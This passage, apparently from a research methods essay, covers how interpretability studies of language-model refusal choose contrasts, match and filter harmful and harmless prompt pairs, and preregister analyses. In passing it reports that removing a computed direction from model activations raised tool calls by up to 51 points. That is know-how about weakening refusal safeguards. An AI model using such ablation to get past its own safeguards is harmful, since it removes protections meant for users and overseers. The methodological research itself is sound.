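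| What was matched | Sentence frame, number of tokens and final punctuation, but not topic |
| How prompts were filtered | Dropped 60 pairs: the model answered 41 harmful prompts and refused 19 harmless ones |
| Replacement values | The activation from the harmless prompt in the same pair, at the last template token |
| Controls | Activations from a second harmless prompt; random components of the same number and type |
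| Results under another contrast | The same harmful prompts paired with Alpaca prompts: four of six attention heads recur |

Phrasing the research question with "rather than" is useful because the researcher must then name both the other outcome and the other input. A researcher who can only ask "Why does the model refuse?" probably hasn't chosen a contrast yet.

Researchers should also report any differences they failed to remove between the contrasted examples. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* reports that its safe examples had the same topics and tone as the harmful ones but were only about half as long. Readers can then judge whether length might explain the result. Controls for probes should include a classifier given only the words, like the one Wang and colleagues used.

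The last row adds the most work because the researcher has to run part of the study twice. It is also the hardest item for readers to supply themselves, since they can't work out from a description of the prompts how other prompts would have changed the result.

### What matching and filtering cost

Matched prompts are often artificial. Nawal and colleagues could split only 147 of their 296 harmful requests into three parts. Most of those they left out asked for copyrighted text or depended on added context. They acknowledge that their edits changed a request's meaning and wording and sometimes made it less natural, so they don't attribute the 19-point effect to harmful meaning alone. A separate check accepted all three parts in only 86 of the 147 requests, but the average effects were almost the same in those 86, so badly chosen parts probably don't explain the result. The check doesn't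 show whether the result holds for the requests they left out.

Filtering removes more prompts, and not at random. The 213 groups that Son and colleagues used came from 384 pairs of refused prompts, so the last stages of selection removed 45%, probably including many borderline cases. Researchers could keep the rejected groups as a separate test set and report whether the direction still works on them.

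Researchers can look for pairs in records of real conversations instead of writing them. *RAW* (2026), which studies how users react to refusals, matched refused and answered messages from such records. Matching on a risk score alone paired messages that were equally risky but asked for unrelated things. Also requiring similar content removed those pairs and left 61 in one part of the data. In one pair, the messages were identical, but the model had refused in one conversation and answered in the other.

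Pairs like these, taken from real conversations, avoid invented wording, but there may be too few to compute a stable direction. Some came from users who had filled in the same template with different words, so real conversations can contain artificial prompts too. A reasonable compromise is to compute the direction from pairs written for the study and test it on real ones.

### Choosing the contrast in advance

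Trying many contrasts makes it easier to find one that gives a pleasing result. Six harmless sets, three token positions and two scores allow 36 analyses. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. In practice the analyses would overlap, so the true figure would be lower but still far above 5%.

The experiment by Nawal and colleagues gives an idea of how much selection can inflate a result. They computed a direction for the requested operation and removed it from the activations of seven models. Tool calls rose by 13 to 51 percentage points in five of the models when they chose the layer and measured the effect on the same prompts. When they used separate prompts for the two steps, tool calls rose by 2 to 10 points in four models, and the intervals for the other three included zero. The two analyses also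 differed in other ways, so selection may not account for the whole gap.

Before running the confirming experiment, a researcher can reduce this problem by writing down the main contrast, one or two alternatives, the rules for dropping prompts and the result that would count against the claim. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* declared its three interaction tests in advance and corrected for multiple tests. This fits with Heimersheim and Nanda's advice. The researcher can explore freely with narrow contrasts on one set of prompts, then settle on the broader contrasts and run them once on new prompts.

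A contrast fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Committing to compare AdvBench with Alpaca, for example, doesn't remove any difference in topic between them. The plan should also leave room for later ideas. Luo and colleagues fixed their tests beforehand, but only afterwards thought of comparing each control direction's effect with its cosine. They reported that comparison as unplanned and left the original verdict unchanged.
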